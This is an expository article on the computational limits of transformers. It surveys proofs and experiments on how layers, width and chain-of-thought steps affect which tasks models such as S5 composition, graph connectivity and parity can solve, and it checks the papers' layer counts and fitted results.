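With L + 1 layers, one head per layer is enough for the task, and the width only has to grow as a power of log n, whereas with L layers it has to grow as a power of n. Each table entry stores its index as a string of bits. In each layer, the head does one lookup by scoring each entry on how many of those bits match the index being looked up, then multiplying the score by a large factor so that the exact match gets nearly all the weight.

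A chain of thought can replace the extra layers, because a one-layer transformer can do one lookup, write the result as a token, and use it for the next lookup. Earlier proofs that a chain of thought adds power relied on conjectures such as P not being contained in TC0, while this one relies on none. But Peng and colleagues show that a single layer needs on the order of √(n/(Hdp)) written tokens for some long compositions of functions with n entries.

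### Why the proof does not work for encoders

An encoder is a transformer whose positions can also attend to later ones. Its first layer can copy the query to every position, and each table entry can then look up the next table at once. The chains of lookups double in length with every layer, like the blocks of permutations in the pairing method for S5, so the construction by Chen and colleagues uses at most 2 log₂ L + 1 layers to compose L functions. For 64 functions, that is 13 layers, while a narrow decoder needs 65 on long enough prompts. A decoder could use the same shortcut if the query came first in the prompt.

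Nobody has proved a comparable limit for encoders on any task, and doing so would mean solving a hard problem about circuits. Chen and colleagues show that an encoder with 6L layers can imitate any circuit of depth L made of symmetric gates, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are on. If the circuit has s wires, the encoder needs an Hdp of about (s/n)². (It may use different weights at each position, which the limit for decoders also allows.)

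A proof that 18-layer encoders need an Hdp of at least n^ε for some task would also show that symmetric circuits of depth three need about n^(1+ε/2) wires for that task. Chen and colleagues know of no non-trivial bound even for such circuits with a linear number of wires. The wire bound for parity does not apply to symmetric circuits, because a single symmetric gate computes parity. Progress on threshold circuits has also been slow. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) lists faster-than-linear bounds on the number of gates only for depths two and three.

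Decoders avoid this obstacle because the imitation needs information to flow in both directions. In a decoder, earlier positions receive no information from later ones, and the proof relies on this.

### How long the prompt has to be

The same 32 heads of dimension 128 at 16 bits give an Hdp of 65,536, or 2¹⁶. For one layer, the theorem requires this to be at most n^(1/16), so it applies only when n is at least 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ tokens, which is longer than any prompt will ever be. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so n must be at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, a number with 1,234 digits.

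Even these figures are slightly too low, because the theorem assumes at least log₂ n bits of precision, and 16 bits would not be enough for such prompts. With the required precision, the figure for one layer rises to about 2³²⁶.

Much of this probably comes from the method of proof. Peng and colleagues' argument for a single layer, on a closely related task, already applies at a few thousand entries. A better proof might similarly lower the numbers for several layers, but nobody has found one.

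The theorem shows that for every fixed number of layers, there is a task that a narrow decoder cannot do on long enough prompts but can do easily with one more layer. It gives no reason to expect a 30-layer model to fail on any prompt that someone could actually write.

The result on composing functions also doesn't help separate TC0 from NC1. Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026) note in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* that AC0 circuits can look up an entry in a table, and a fixed number of such lookups in sequence still takes constant depth. The task is hard for a decoder only because each position can receive so little information, and with enough width the last position could take in the whole prompt. The limit on S5, by contrast, would hold for any polynomial width, but it depends on a conjecture.

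The limit does not automatically apply to other tasks. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) points out that ordinary multi-hop questions, such as "who is the teacher of Ana's mother's boss?", have no extra query values like the year and the age. It appears to be an open question whether a similar bound holds for them.

The method does extend to some newer architectures that replace most attention layers with linear attention, which needs less compute and keeps a running state. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that one full attention layer followed by 4,096 linear ones cannot compose two functions in this sense, while three full layers can. Their condition on prompt length is even stricter, and they caution that the practical implications need testing.

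### Counting blocks of letters

In Chen and colleagues' construction with L + 1 layers, the network changes with the length of the prompt. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves, again without any conjecture, that extra layers also add power when the same weights must work at every length.

The task is to recognise strings with a given number of alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a. The string aabbba, for example, has three blocks. For every k, a transformer with k + 1 layers can recognise the strings with exactly k + 1 blocks, but no transformer with k layers can.

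This holds for transformers that round every number to a fixed precision, except the sums inside attention. Rounding those sums too would make attention weights become zero on long inputs. Yang and colleagues show that such transformers are equivalent to programs in C-RASP, a small language for counting the earlier positions where a condition holds and comparing the counts. Each layer corresponds to one level of nested counting.

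A program with one level can compare the number of a's with the number of b's, but it can detect almost nothing about their order. We can reduce deeper programs to this case by drawing a string as a path that goes one step right for each a and one step up for each b. Each comparison at the lowest level corresponds to a straight line across this picture. There are only finitely many lines, so a large enough rectangle contains a smaller one, still as large as we like, that no line crosses. We can fix the beginning and end of the string so that the rest of the path stays inside the smaller rectangle. The results of the lowest comparisons then stay the same along that part, so we can remove those comparisons from the program.

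Repeating this removes one level at a time until only one is left. The remaining program gives the same output whether the b's come before or after the a's in the free part of the string. One order gives k + 1 blocks and the other gives k + 3, so the program gets one of them wrong.

Yang and colleagues also trained networks on strings of 201 to 250 letters and tested them on strings of up to 400. The networks had to predict which letters could come next, a slightly easier task for which k layers should handle k + 2 blocks but not k + 3. One layer scored 100 percent on three blocks and 22 percent on four, and two layers scored 100 percent on four and 51 percent on five. The boundary was less sharp for deeper networks. Five layers scored 75 percent on eight blocks, one block above the predicted limit. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out only a perfect solution for all lengths.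 Ten layers scored 62 percent on twelve blocks, although suitable weights exist, so the problem was probably in training.

The model leaves out some abilities of real transformers. With fixed precision, a vector cannot hold the index of a position in an arbitrarily long input. The theorem about blocks also assumes that the network has no position encoding. A network that could see the previous letter would only have to count changes of letter, so more blocks would not require more layers. Yang and colleagues prove a similar hierarchy for three common position encodings, using a different family of strings. They left those encodings out of their experiments because they expected the failures to appear only on extremely long inputs.

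## Proofs about added layers and added width

A network can overcome the limit on S5 if its depth grows, even slowly, with the length of the input. Combining rearrangements in pairs takes 10 rounds for a list of a thousand and 20 for a list of a million. The method also works for many processes that don't involve rearranging objects.

### Pairing for any finite-state process

A finite-state process is always in one of a fixed set of states, and each input determines the next state from the current one. For example, a robot in a corridor of four squares steps left or right on command and stays put when a wall blocks it. Each command can be written as four digits, which give the robot's new square if it started in square 1, 2, 3 or 4. "Right" is 2344 and "left" is 1123. Right followed by left is 1233, which no later command can undo, because robots that start in squares 3 and 4 end up in the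 same place. Pairing still works, because it requires only that the grouping of commands not change the result.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, build transformers that use this fact. Each position starts with a table like 2344 for its own input and combines it with the table one position back, then two back, then four, doubling the distance each round. After three rounds, the table at position 50 gives the effect of the last eight commands on a robot in any square, but not yet the robot's actual square. After seven rounds, each of 100 positions has a table covering every input so far, and applying that table to the starting state gives the current state. The number of layers grows as the logarithm of the input length. The size of the vectors grows only with the number of states, and the size of the feed-forward stage grows with the square of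 that number.

Some processes need even less depth. In 1965, Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published a proof that every finite-state process can be broken into simple parts, much as whole numbers can be factored into primes. If the only parts are counters that wrap around and memory cells that inputs can overwrite, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length. A slightly modified transformer can track the corridor robot in two layers by finding the last time the robot stood at a wall. S5 contains another kind of part, and a constant-depth solution for any process with such a part would mean that TC0 and NC1 are equal.

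### Why a shortcut can fail on longer inputs

Liu and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 finite-state processes, using random sequences of 100 inputs. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99 percent accuracy on new sequences of that length for every process, including S5. Training was erratic, and accuracy sometimes fell as it continued. Success also depended heavily on showing the transformers the correct state at every position during training. When the researchers hid more of these states, the transformers often failed on S5, while a recurrent network, which updates its state one input at a time, still learned it.

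In tests on parity and nested brackets, the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply beyond the training length, and the recurrent network's did not. The drop is unsurprising for a transformer that combines inputs in pairs, because seven rounds cover at most 128 inputs and an eighth would have to look back 128 positions. Sequences of 100 inputs never require that, so training on them does not train the network to use any spare layers for an eighth round.

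Shortcuts based on counting have a different weakness. A network can compute parity by counting the ones and then deciding whether the total is odd, but it has to learn the second step from the totals in its training data, and a million random strings of 100 bits will rarely include one with more than 75 ones. Accuracy fell when the proportion of ones changed, even when the strings stayed the same length. Randomly shifting the position codes during training, so that the network had seen the later codes, helped with longer strings but did not fix the problem.

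### Repeating one block of layers

The weights in Liu and colleagues' pairing construction depend on the length of the input. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal remove this dependence with a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly. They prove that for any regular language, one fixed set of weights can recognise the language at every input length n if the network runs a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times (log₂ n rounded up) and then nine final layers. A regular language is the set of strings that leave a given finite-state process in one of certain chosen states.

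For example, with 13 inputs, the loop starts with all 13 tokens in play. Token 13 has no partner, so an end marker collects its input, while tokens 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 each combine with the token before them. These six then pair off into tokens 4, 8 and 12, which hold four inputs each. Token 12 now has no partner, so the marker puts inputs 9 to 12 in front of input 13. Meanwhile, token 8 combines with token 4 and so holds inputs 1 to 8, which the marker adds to the front to complete the product.

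Most of the eight layers are needed because a repeated block has no record of which round it is in. For each token, the block has to count the tokens still in play up to that position and check whether the total is even. It does this check with the general method for computing remainders, which takes seven layers. If every layer has its own weights, the designer can build the round number into them, and a round then takes only four layers.

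Merrill and Sabharwal's second construction decides whether a path leads from one vertex of a graph to another. Let B_ℓ(i, j) be true if a path of at most 2^ℓ arrows leads from i to j. Then

B_{ℓ+1}(i, j) is true exactly when B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are both true for some k.

One layer checks every combination of i, k and j in parallel. The next layer averages the results over k, and the average is above zero exactly when at least one k is a valid midpoint. Seven rounds are enough for 128 vertices because a shortest path has at most 127 arrows.

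### Checking the layer counts

Merrill and Sabharwal state that 32 layers are enough to recognize regular languages on strings of up to 107 tokens and to decide connectivity on graphs of up to 128 vertices. With 80 layers, their figures rise to about 440,000 tokens and 2.1 billion vertices. The graph figures agree with their theorem, but the string figures are slightly too high.

The string figures come from the version with separate weights, which needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers. For n = 107, log₂ n is about 6.74, which rounds up to 7, so the network needs 4 × 7 + 5 = 33 layers. The figure of 107 comes from solving the formula without rounding up. The construction with shared weights is far more expensive:

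| Construction | Layers | Needed for n = 107 | Largest n with 32 layers | Largest n with 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular language, looped | 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9 | 65 | 4 | 256 |
| Regular language, separate weights | 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 | 33 | 64 | 262,144 |
| Connectivity, looped | 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 | 32 | 128 | about 2.1 billion |

The slip does not affect the logarithmic growth. A bigger problem with the graph figures is that the input must include n³ padding tokens as working space for the combinations of i, k and j. That is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 vertices and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion vertices, so the input would become impossibly long well before depth became the limit.

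### Depth and width in training

Extra width cannot replace the extra rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal extend the TC0 limit to networks whose width grows polynomially with n, as long as a program with logarithmic memory can compute the weights. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a fixed-depth network would therefore need width that grows faster than any polynomial to solve S5 at every length.

Width can reduce the number of rounds somewhat. A network wide enough to combine four rearrangements at a time would need half as many rounds as one that combines two. But a polynomial-size table can combine only a number of rearrangements proportional to log n at a time, so the number of rounds still increases without limit as n grows.

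In their training experiment, Merrill and Sabharwal used only the 60 permutations in S5 that an even number of swaps can produce. Their networks had separate weights in each layer and learned from 100 million lists, each labeled with the correct running result at every position. Training directly on long lists failed, so they started with lists of two and kept doubling the length. For each network they recorded n, the furthest position where accuracy was at least 95 percent, and they kept the best run for each size.

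With vectors of 512 numbers and 6 to 24 layers, the results followed

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8,

where d is the number of layers. The fit was close (r² = 0.93). On this line, 6 layers reach position 23 and 24 layers reach about 310. The researchers then held the depth at 6 and varied the width w from 128 to 1,024, which gave

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7,

with r² = 0.98. Doubling the width added about seven positions, and the widest networks reached about position 30. If that line continued, a six-layer network would need a width of several hundred trillion to match the 24-layer one. Nobody should trust an extrapolation that far, but the contrast with depth is very large.

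Merrill and Sabharwal take the slope of 4.8 as a good match for the 4 layers per doubling in their proof. The absolute numbers seem to match less well. Their hand-built network with 24 layers is guaranteed to work only up to length 16, far below 310, although that guarantee is for perfect accuracy rather than 95 percent. The fitted line also cannot hold for short lists, since it gives a negative number of layers for a list of eight. The trained networks may have used a quite different method with a similar slope.

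The evidence on width is weaker. Results at four widths, ranging from roughly 9 to 30 positions, can't reliably distinguish exponential growth from a steep polynomial. Merrill and Sabharwal present the exponential relation as confirming their theorem, but the theorem predicts only faster-than-polynomial growth.

The maximum length of the training lists also limited what the experiment could measure. The main text gives this maximum as up to 1,024, while the appendix gives 128 for some runs and 512 for others. The first 24-layer networks reached the 128 limit, so the researchers ran more with longer lists. All the measured lengths were within the training range, so the experiment shows what networks can learn when training includes the hard cases. It does not show whether depth helps a network trained only on short lists, which later experiments with looped networks address.

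### Layers as rounds of messages

Computer scientists studied a similar constraint in data centres long before transformers existed. In their model, called massively parallel computation, many machines split an input that is far too large for any one of them. In each round, a machine can do any computation on the data in its own memory, then send and receive at most as many words as that memory holds. Researchers measure an algorithm by the number of rounds it needs.

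*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) shows that an algorithm with R rounds can be converted into a transformer with R + 1 layers. Conversely, machines can simulate a transformer with L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L, if the transformer's width is well below the input length N. The simulation assigns one machine to each token and a separate machine to each pair of tokens to compute their attention score. Other machines carry the weighted sums back.

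Translating the machines into a transformer requires vectors of dimension about N^(4δ) if each machine has a memory of N^δ words. The result is useful only for δ below one quarter, because beyond that point a single vector could hold the entire input.

Known algorithms for data centres then translate directly into transformers. Sanford and colleagues convert an algorithm from *Deterministic Massively Parallel Connectivity* (2021), by Sam Coy and Artur Czumaj, into a transformer that finds the connected parts of a graph in about log D layers, where D is the largest distance between two connected vertices. This construction needs no padding tokens, and its width can be any small power of N. But it lets each token compute an arbitrary function in one step, with different functions at different positions, which is much more than Merrill and Sabharwal's model allows.

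### The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture

Sanford and colleagues also argue, assuming the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, that narrow transformers cannot do much better than log D layers. The conjecture concerns machines working in rounds to decide whether a graph is one ring of N vertices or two separate rings of N/2. Every vertex has two neighbours in both cases, so a small neighbourhood doesn't reveal the answer. The machines can double the stretch of ring they have mapped in each round. The conjecture is that they can't do substantially better, and that the task therefore takes on the order of log N rounds when each machine's memory is at most N^δ words for some δ < 1.

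The conjecture still appears to be open as of December 2026. In *Equivalence Classes and Conditional Hardness in Massively Parallel Computations* (2020), Danupon Nanongkai and Michele Scquizzato call the conjecture widely believed but say it is unclear whether it is true. None of the *OpenAI Math Collection*'s 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science settles it.

Proving the conjecture would also show that NC1 ≠ L, a major result about circuits. Each gate in an NC1 circuit has only two inputs, so it depends on at most N^δ of the values δ log₂ N levels below it. One machine can hold that many values, so machines can evaluate the circuit δ log₂ N levels at a time and finish in a constant number of steps. A proof of the conjecture would therefore put the ring problem outside NC1. The ring problem is in L, because a computer can solve it in logarithmic memory by walking around the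 ring and counting.

The conjecture has survived partly because many other problems depend on it. According to *Fully Scalable Massively Parallel Algorithms for Embedded Planar Graphs* (2023), a constant-round algorithm for the rings would give constant-round algorithms for counting connected components, testing whether a graph can be drawn without crossings, and finding a minimum cut. The conjecture fails in more powerful models. A machine with enough memory for the whole ring can solve the problem alone, and Moses Charikar, Weiyun Ma and Li-Yang Tan note in *New lower bounds for Massively Parallel Computation from query complexity* (2020) that the conjecture also fails when machines can read data adaptively within a round. The second exception does not apply to attention, because a layer computes all its scores before any of the fetched information arrives.

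### Following pointers

Sanford and colleagues tested logarithmic depth on a task they call k-hop. In each hop, the model finds the last earlier occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. In "baebcabebdea", the first hop goes from the final "a" to the "b" after the previous "a". The second goes from that "b" to the "c" after the previous "b", so the answer for k = 2 is "c".

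Following the hops one at a time takes k steps, but a transformer can follow all k in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (the brackets mean rounding down), with a single head and vectors of constant dimension. Once every position stores the location one hop away, it can look up the location stored there, which is two hops away. Repeating this gives four hops, then eight. This works in a decoder because every hop leads backwards, unlike in Chen and colleagues' task, where the query comes last.

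The researchers trained networks of two to six layers on strings of 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet, with k from 0 to 16. Four layers handled k up to about 4, five layers up to 8, and six layers up to 16, as the formula predicts. The networks' attention patterns resembled the pointers in the hand-built solution. Here too, every value of k appeared in training.

Sanford and colleagues prove, without the ring conjecture, that recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba need at least k layers or a width on the order of N/k⁶. This is a real difference in how the requirements grow, but the constraint is weak at ordinary sizes because N/k⁶ is only one for a million tokens (N) and ten hops (k).

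### When width can replace depth

Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025) prove in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* that two layers can solve the ring problem if the width of the vectors grows in proportion to the number of vertices. A ring has only as many edges as vertices, so attention can pack the whole graph into one token's vector, and the feed-forward stage can then compute the answer. Graphs with many more edges are harder to fit, but a random compression method lets a slightly wider network determine with high probability whether they are connected.

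This result is compatible with Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem that polynomial width cannot take a fixed-depth transformer beyond TC0, because the two papers define the feed-forward stage differently. Yehudai and colleagues let it compute any function of a token's vector and count only the attention layers. Width replaces rounds of communication, and the feed-forward stage does the serial computation, following the ring step by step without adding to the depth. Merrill and Sabharwal use an ordinary feed-forward stage with one hidden layer, so all those steps would count toward depth.

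Other tasks depend more on attention and require width. Suppose each token represents one vertex of a graph and receives a table row showing which vertices it points to, and the model must decide whether any two vertices point to each other. Yehudai and colleagues prove that with m-dimensional vectors, p bits per number, H heads and L layers, the product mpHL must grow at least in proportion to the number of vertices, n. Halving the width doubles the number of layers the bound requires, so logarithmic depth cannot compensate for a network that is much too narrow. The proof does not rely on a conjecture, but the bound depends on presenting the graph this way. If no vertex has more than d connections, a single layer with a width of about d log n is enough.

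Their constructions are most relevant to small graphs. In many standard datasets, including those of molecules, the average graph has fewer than 40 vertices, and a vector can have more dimensions than that. In experiments with a fixed number of parameters, Yehudai and colleagues found tasks where shallow, wide networks were as accurate as deep ones and ran much faster, because hardware can process a wide layer in parallel. The constructions are less relevant to a language model with a prompt of 100,000 tokens, because its vectors have far fewer dimensions than the prompt has tokens.

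### The limit on logarithmic depth

Even if a transformer's depth grows as a fixed power of log n, it cannot solve any P-complete problem unless NC = P. NC is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve at such depths, and each transformer layer translates into a constant number of circuit levels, so the network stays inside NC. For an input of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20 and its square is about 400, while a circuit described in the input can have many thousands of levels.

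Pairing fails when rules have several conditions. Consider the problem of deciding whether a conclusion follows from some starting facts and rules such as "if A and B, then C". If every rule has one condition, this is graph connectivity, and two rules combine into one of the same form. For example, "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" give "if A, then C". With two conditions, "if A and B, then C" and "if C and D, then E" give "if A and B and D, then E", which has three conditions. The next round of pairing can produce still longer rules, so the summaries no longer stay small. The general problem is P-complete.

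Circuit evaluation has the same difficulty. One could treat the values on one level of the circuit as the state of a finite-state process, but a level with 100 gates has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. Liu and colleagues' construction would need vectors of roughly that size.

Most theorists believe that NC ≠ P, but nobody has proved it. NC ≠ P is a stronger assumption than TC0 ≠ P. November's proof that VP ≠ VNP doesn't help settle the question, because that separation cannot come from a lack of depth. Leslie Valiant and colleagues showed in 1983 that polynomial-size algebraic circuits for polynomials of moderate degree can always be rearranged to have a depth of about log² n.

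A small change to a problem can move it across the limit. A context-free grammar is a set of rewriting rules that can describe nested structures such as brackets or program code. Circuits of logarithmic depth can decide whether a string obeys a grammar fixed in advance, but Merrill and Sabharwal note that the problem is P-complete when the grammar is part of the prompt.

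## Proofs about written reasoning steps

With enough written steps, a fixed-depth transformer can solve every problem in P. That includes the rule and grammar problems that networks of logarithmic depth cannot solve if NC ≠ P. Each written token carries a result back to the first layer, so a 30-layer model that writes 400 tokens before answering performs about 12,000 rounds of attention in sequence.

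However, a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 passes on less than 16 bits of information, while a single round of pairing on a list of 400 permutations produces 200 new results. Written steps therefore suit methods that pass only a small result from one step to the next, such as working through the list from left to right.

### A long list as many lists of two

For S5, the model can write the running result after each entry. It starts from 12345, where nothing has moved. With the four permutations from the earlier example, the steps are:

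| Step | Result so far | Next entry in the list | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12345 | 42315 | 42315 |
| 2 | 42315 | 12534 | 32514 |
| 3 | 32514 | 21345 | 31524 |
| 4 | 31524 | 23451 | 42135 |

Each row is an S5 problem with a list of two permutations, which a lookup table of 14,400 entries solves. A list of 400 permutations takes 400 such rows, and the last composition is no harder than the first.

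Finding the next entry gets harder as the list grows, because the model has to track its position in the list. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, solve this by averaging. The input begins with a special marker, and every token is assigned a number, which is 1 for the marker and 0 for all others. At each entry, the model averages this number over all the tokens before it. The third entry has three tokens before it, so its average is 1/3. At the third written step, a head averages the same number over the marker and the two previous written tokens, and also gets 1/3. Another head then finds the entry with the matching average.

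To compare two averages, the network turns each average x into the vector (x, 1, −x, −1) and scales it to length one. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if the averages are equal. For entries 3 and 4 it is 0.997, but for entries 399 and 400 it is only about 2 parts in 100 billion below 1. The proof therefore assumes saturated attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score, however small the difference, and splits it evenly between tied scores. It also lets the precision grow with the logarithm of the total length. A real network with softmax attention and 16-bit numbers would need another way to keep track of its position.

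If a trained network gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 400 steps without a mistake on only about 2 percent of lists.

### One gate per token

Running results are a special case of a much more general method. Li and colleagues prove that if circuits with T(n) gates solve a problem, where T is any polynomial, then so can constant-depth transformers that write on the order of T(n) tokens. The vectors need only about log n numbers, each with a constant number of bits. In symbols,

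SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1],

where SIZE[T(n)] is the set of problems that circuits with on the order of T(n) gates can solve. The three entries on the right give the number of written steps, the size of the vectors and the bits per number, all up to constant factors.

The transformer computes one gate per token. Suppose a circuit has two inputs, numbered 1 and 2. Gate 3 is the NOT of input 1, and gate 4 is the AND of input 2 and gate 3. The designer puts this wiring into the position encodings, so that each position specifies the next gate's type and where its inputs are. If the inputs are 0 and 1, position 2 specifies a NOT of token 1, so the model reads the 0 and writes 1 as token 3. Position 3 specifies an AND of tokens 2 and 3, which are both 1, so the model writes 1. The vectors grow with log n because they hold the gates' numbers in binary.

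This proves, without relying on any conjecture, that written steps add power to models with constant precision. Without those steps, such models can compute only AC0 functions. Parity is not in AC0, but a circuit with a linear number of gates computes it. For models with logarithmic precision, the same conclusion depends on the unproved assumption that some problem with polynomial-size circuits is outside TC0.

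The wiring is in the position encodings, so the theorem allows a different transformer for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for S5 uses the same weights at every length, which is closer to what people want from a trained model.

T(n) is also the number of gates in the circuit, not its depth. A circuit with a million gates in 20 levels can be evaluated in 20 parallel rounds, but this construction uses a million tokens. It overcomes the limit on serial steps by doing nearly all the work in series, including work that could be done in parallel.

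### Training with and without feedback

Li and colleagues trained transformers of different depths on S5, iterated squaring and circuit evaluation. They compared three kinds of training:

- The model learns only the final answer.
- The model also learns the intermediate results, as labels at earlier positions, but never reads them back.
- The model learns to write the intermediate results and reads them as input for later steps.

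The labels without feedback are a useful control. Intermediate results might help only because they give a model more information about the task during training, and not because they allow extra serial computation. In that case, the labels alone should help as much as labels with feedback.

Each network used vectors of 512 numbers and trained on up to 64 million fresh examples. Without written steps, accuracy on S5 was mostly about 20 percent, the rate expected from guessing each digit from 1 to 5. With written steps, networks with more than a few layers solved the task. Feedback beat both alternatives on all three problems, by the widest margin in shallow networks. For comparison, the researchers also tested addition modulo 7, which threshold circuits can do in constant depth. Shallow networks with labels alone did well on this task at moderate lengths, and feedback mattered more for long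 inputs.

In circuit evaluation, which is P-complete, the prompt describes each gate with four tokens, and the model writes four tokens for each gate, ending with the gate's value. Iterated squaring starts with a number r and squares it repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by p. With r = 3 and p = 7, the results are 2, 4, 2, 4 and so on. Cryptographers assume that no parallel method is much faster than squaring step by step when p is the product of two suitable large primes. Li and colleagues used single primes below 1,000, so the values must start repeating within 1,000 squarings and shortcuts exist. One layer was enough for this task with written steps, but the failures without written steps don't show that the task is inherently serial.

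The S5 results don't show that shallow networks lack suitable weights either, since Liu and colleagues' best transformers solved lists of 100 almost perfectly without written steps. Li and colleagues found experimentally that feedback makes these tasks much easier to learn. They trained a separate network for each length and tested it at that length, so their results don't measure transfer from short lists to long ones.

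### Arithmetic and dynamic programming

Written steps can also follow the methods people learn at school. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, with numbers taken modulo a prime so that each fits in one token. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can solve all of these problems without written steps. With written steps, five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations, and the width can stay fixed as the problems grow.

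For arithmetic, the model carries out one operation at a time and copies the rest of the expression. Modulo 7, it would write

2 × (3 + 6) − 1 = 2 × 2 − 1 = 4 − 1 = 3.

The copying makes this chain much longer than the one for S5. An expression with 50 operations and no brackets has 101 tokens, and each operation removes two, so the successive copies total 2,500 tokens. Copying also requires access to the earlier text. Feng and colleagues prove that recurrent networks of constant size cannot solve these tasks in the same written format.

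The result extends to dynamic programming, a method that splits a problem into smaller ones and solves them in order, so that each can use the earlier answers. A typical example is computing edit distance, the least number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one word into another. For two words of 20 letters, the method fills a table of 441 cells, each of which depends on at most three neighbours. The model can write the table one cell at a time.

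In training experiments on the two school tasks, edit distance, and another dynamic programming problem, models that had to answer immediately mostly scored below 60 percent. Models trained on enough worked solutions learned to write complete solutions themselves.

### What each number of steps allows

Merrill and Sabharwal give upper and lower bounds on what a transformer can compute with t(n) reasoning steps, for any t(n). They compare the transformer with a Turing machine, a simple model of a sequential computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, one cell at a time. A transformer can reproduce t(n) steps of the machine by writing t(n) tokens, plus the tokens of the answer.

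At each step, the transformer writes a token that records only the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions in which it moved. One attention head combines all the past moves to find the machine's current cell. Another finds the last time the machine visited that cell and retrieves the symbol it wrote there.

Conversely, an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer. Each new token attends to at most n + t(n) earlier ones, so the whole run takes about n² + t(n)² operations, up to logarithmic factors. The computer can also store only the written tokens and recompute everything else, which takes memory proportional to t(n) + log n.

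| Written steps, up to constant factors | Known to be enough for | Cannot exceed |
|---|---|---|
| log n | No known problem that needs them | TC0 |
| n | S5 and all other regular languages; anything a Turing machine does in linear time | About n² time, and memory proportional to n |
| n² | Connectivity with arrows | About n⁴ time, and memory proportional to n² |
| Any polynomial | Everything in P | P |

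The result in the last row was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that transformers with no limit on the number of steps can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. With polynomially many steps, they cannot solve problems outside P, and they can solve 3-SAT only if P = NP.

The constructions need saturated attention and a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation, the operation that rescales a network's vectors. The Turing machine construction also needs attention that excludes the current token. The upper limits don't depend on these requirements. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their constructions don't show that training can teach a model to use the steps well.

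Li and colleagues proved the TC0 limit for logarithmic chains, which is tighter than Merrill and Sabharwal's limit of L. A circuit can try every possible chain in parallel and keep the one in which each token is what the model would have written. For an input of 1,024 tokens, a chain of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible chains. That number grows only polynomially with the input length n, at roughly n to the power 15.6. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, log n written tokens cannot solve S5, although log n rounds of pairing can.

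This argument requires a fixed vocabulary. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) points out that if the vocabulary grows polynomially with n, the number of chains stays polynomial only when their length is constant. With such a vocabulary, a single token could identify any position in the input, so it would convey more information as the input grew.

### How many steps are necessary

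It is difficult to prove that an ordinary transformer needs a long chain to solve a particular problem. If a forward pass takes about n² time, a problem that takes t(n) time needs on the order of t(n)/n² written tokens. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) explains that this bound is of little use in practice because almost nobody has proved, for specific problems in P, that the required time grows faster than n. Dividing a linear time bound by n² gives a token count that approaches zero as n grows.

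In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) study transformers in which each attention head attends only to the position with the highest score. This restriction lets them prove, without relying on any conjecture, that computing parity requires a chain of thought whose length is at least proportional to the input length. Writing the running parity after each bit is therefore optimal up to a constant factor.

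A model whose heads each see one position does not always need many steps to take in every bit, because the whole input can influence which position a head selects. For example, one head can compute an AND of a thousand bits without written steps by searching for a 0.

The proof blocks such searches by fixing a small fraction of the input bits in advance. A head that searches for a 0, for example, then always attends to one of the fixed 0s. Amiri and colleagues show that this can be done for every head, after which each vector depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits. Suppose 900 bits remain and each written token depends on at most five of them. A chain of 50 tokens then depends on at most 250 bits. Once those are fixed too, the other 650 can change without affecting the chain or the answer. But changing any one of them changes the parity, so the model must be wrong on some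 inputs.

The same method shows that a hard-attention transformer can recognise any regular language in AC0 with no written steps, but needs a chain that grows at least linearly with input length for any other regular language. No regular language therefore has a minimum chain length that grows like √n. S5 is outside AC0, so the step-by-step trace is as short as possible for hard attention, up to a constant factor.

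Amiri and colleagues also prove linear lower bounds for three other tasks and find chains that come close to them:

| Task | Chain that works | Its length, up to constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two n-digit binary numbers | A method based on the Fourier transform | n log n |
| Finding the median of n numbers | Listing the lower half in order | n |
| Deciding whether a path leads from one vertex to another | Searching outwards from the start | Number of arrows × log of the number of vertices |

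The usual school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. In the training experiments, small transformers learned the shorter method for numbers of up to 16 binary digits. Networks could also learn parity for strings of up to 500 bits from chains that kept only every k-th running result, as long as k was at most about three. This fits the theorem, which rules out chains that grow more slowly than the input but allows chains to be shortened by a constant factor.

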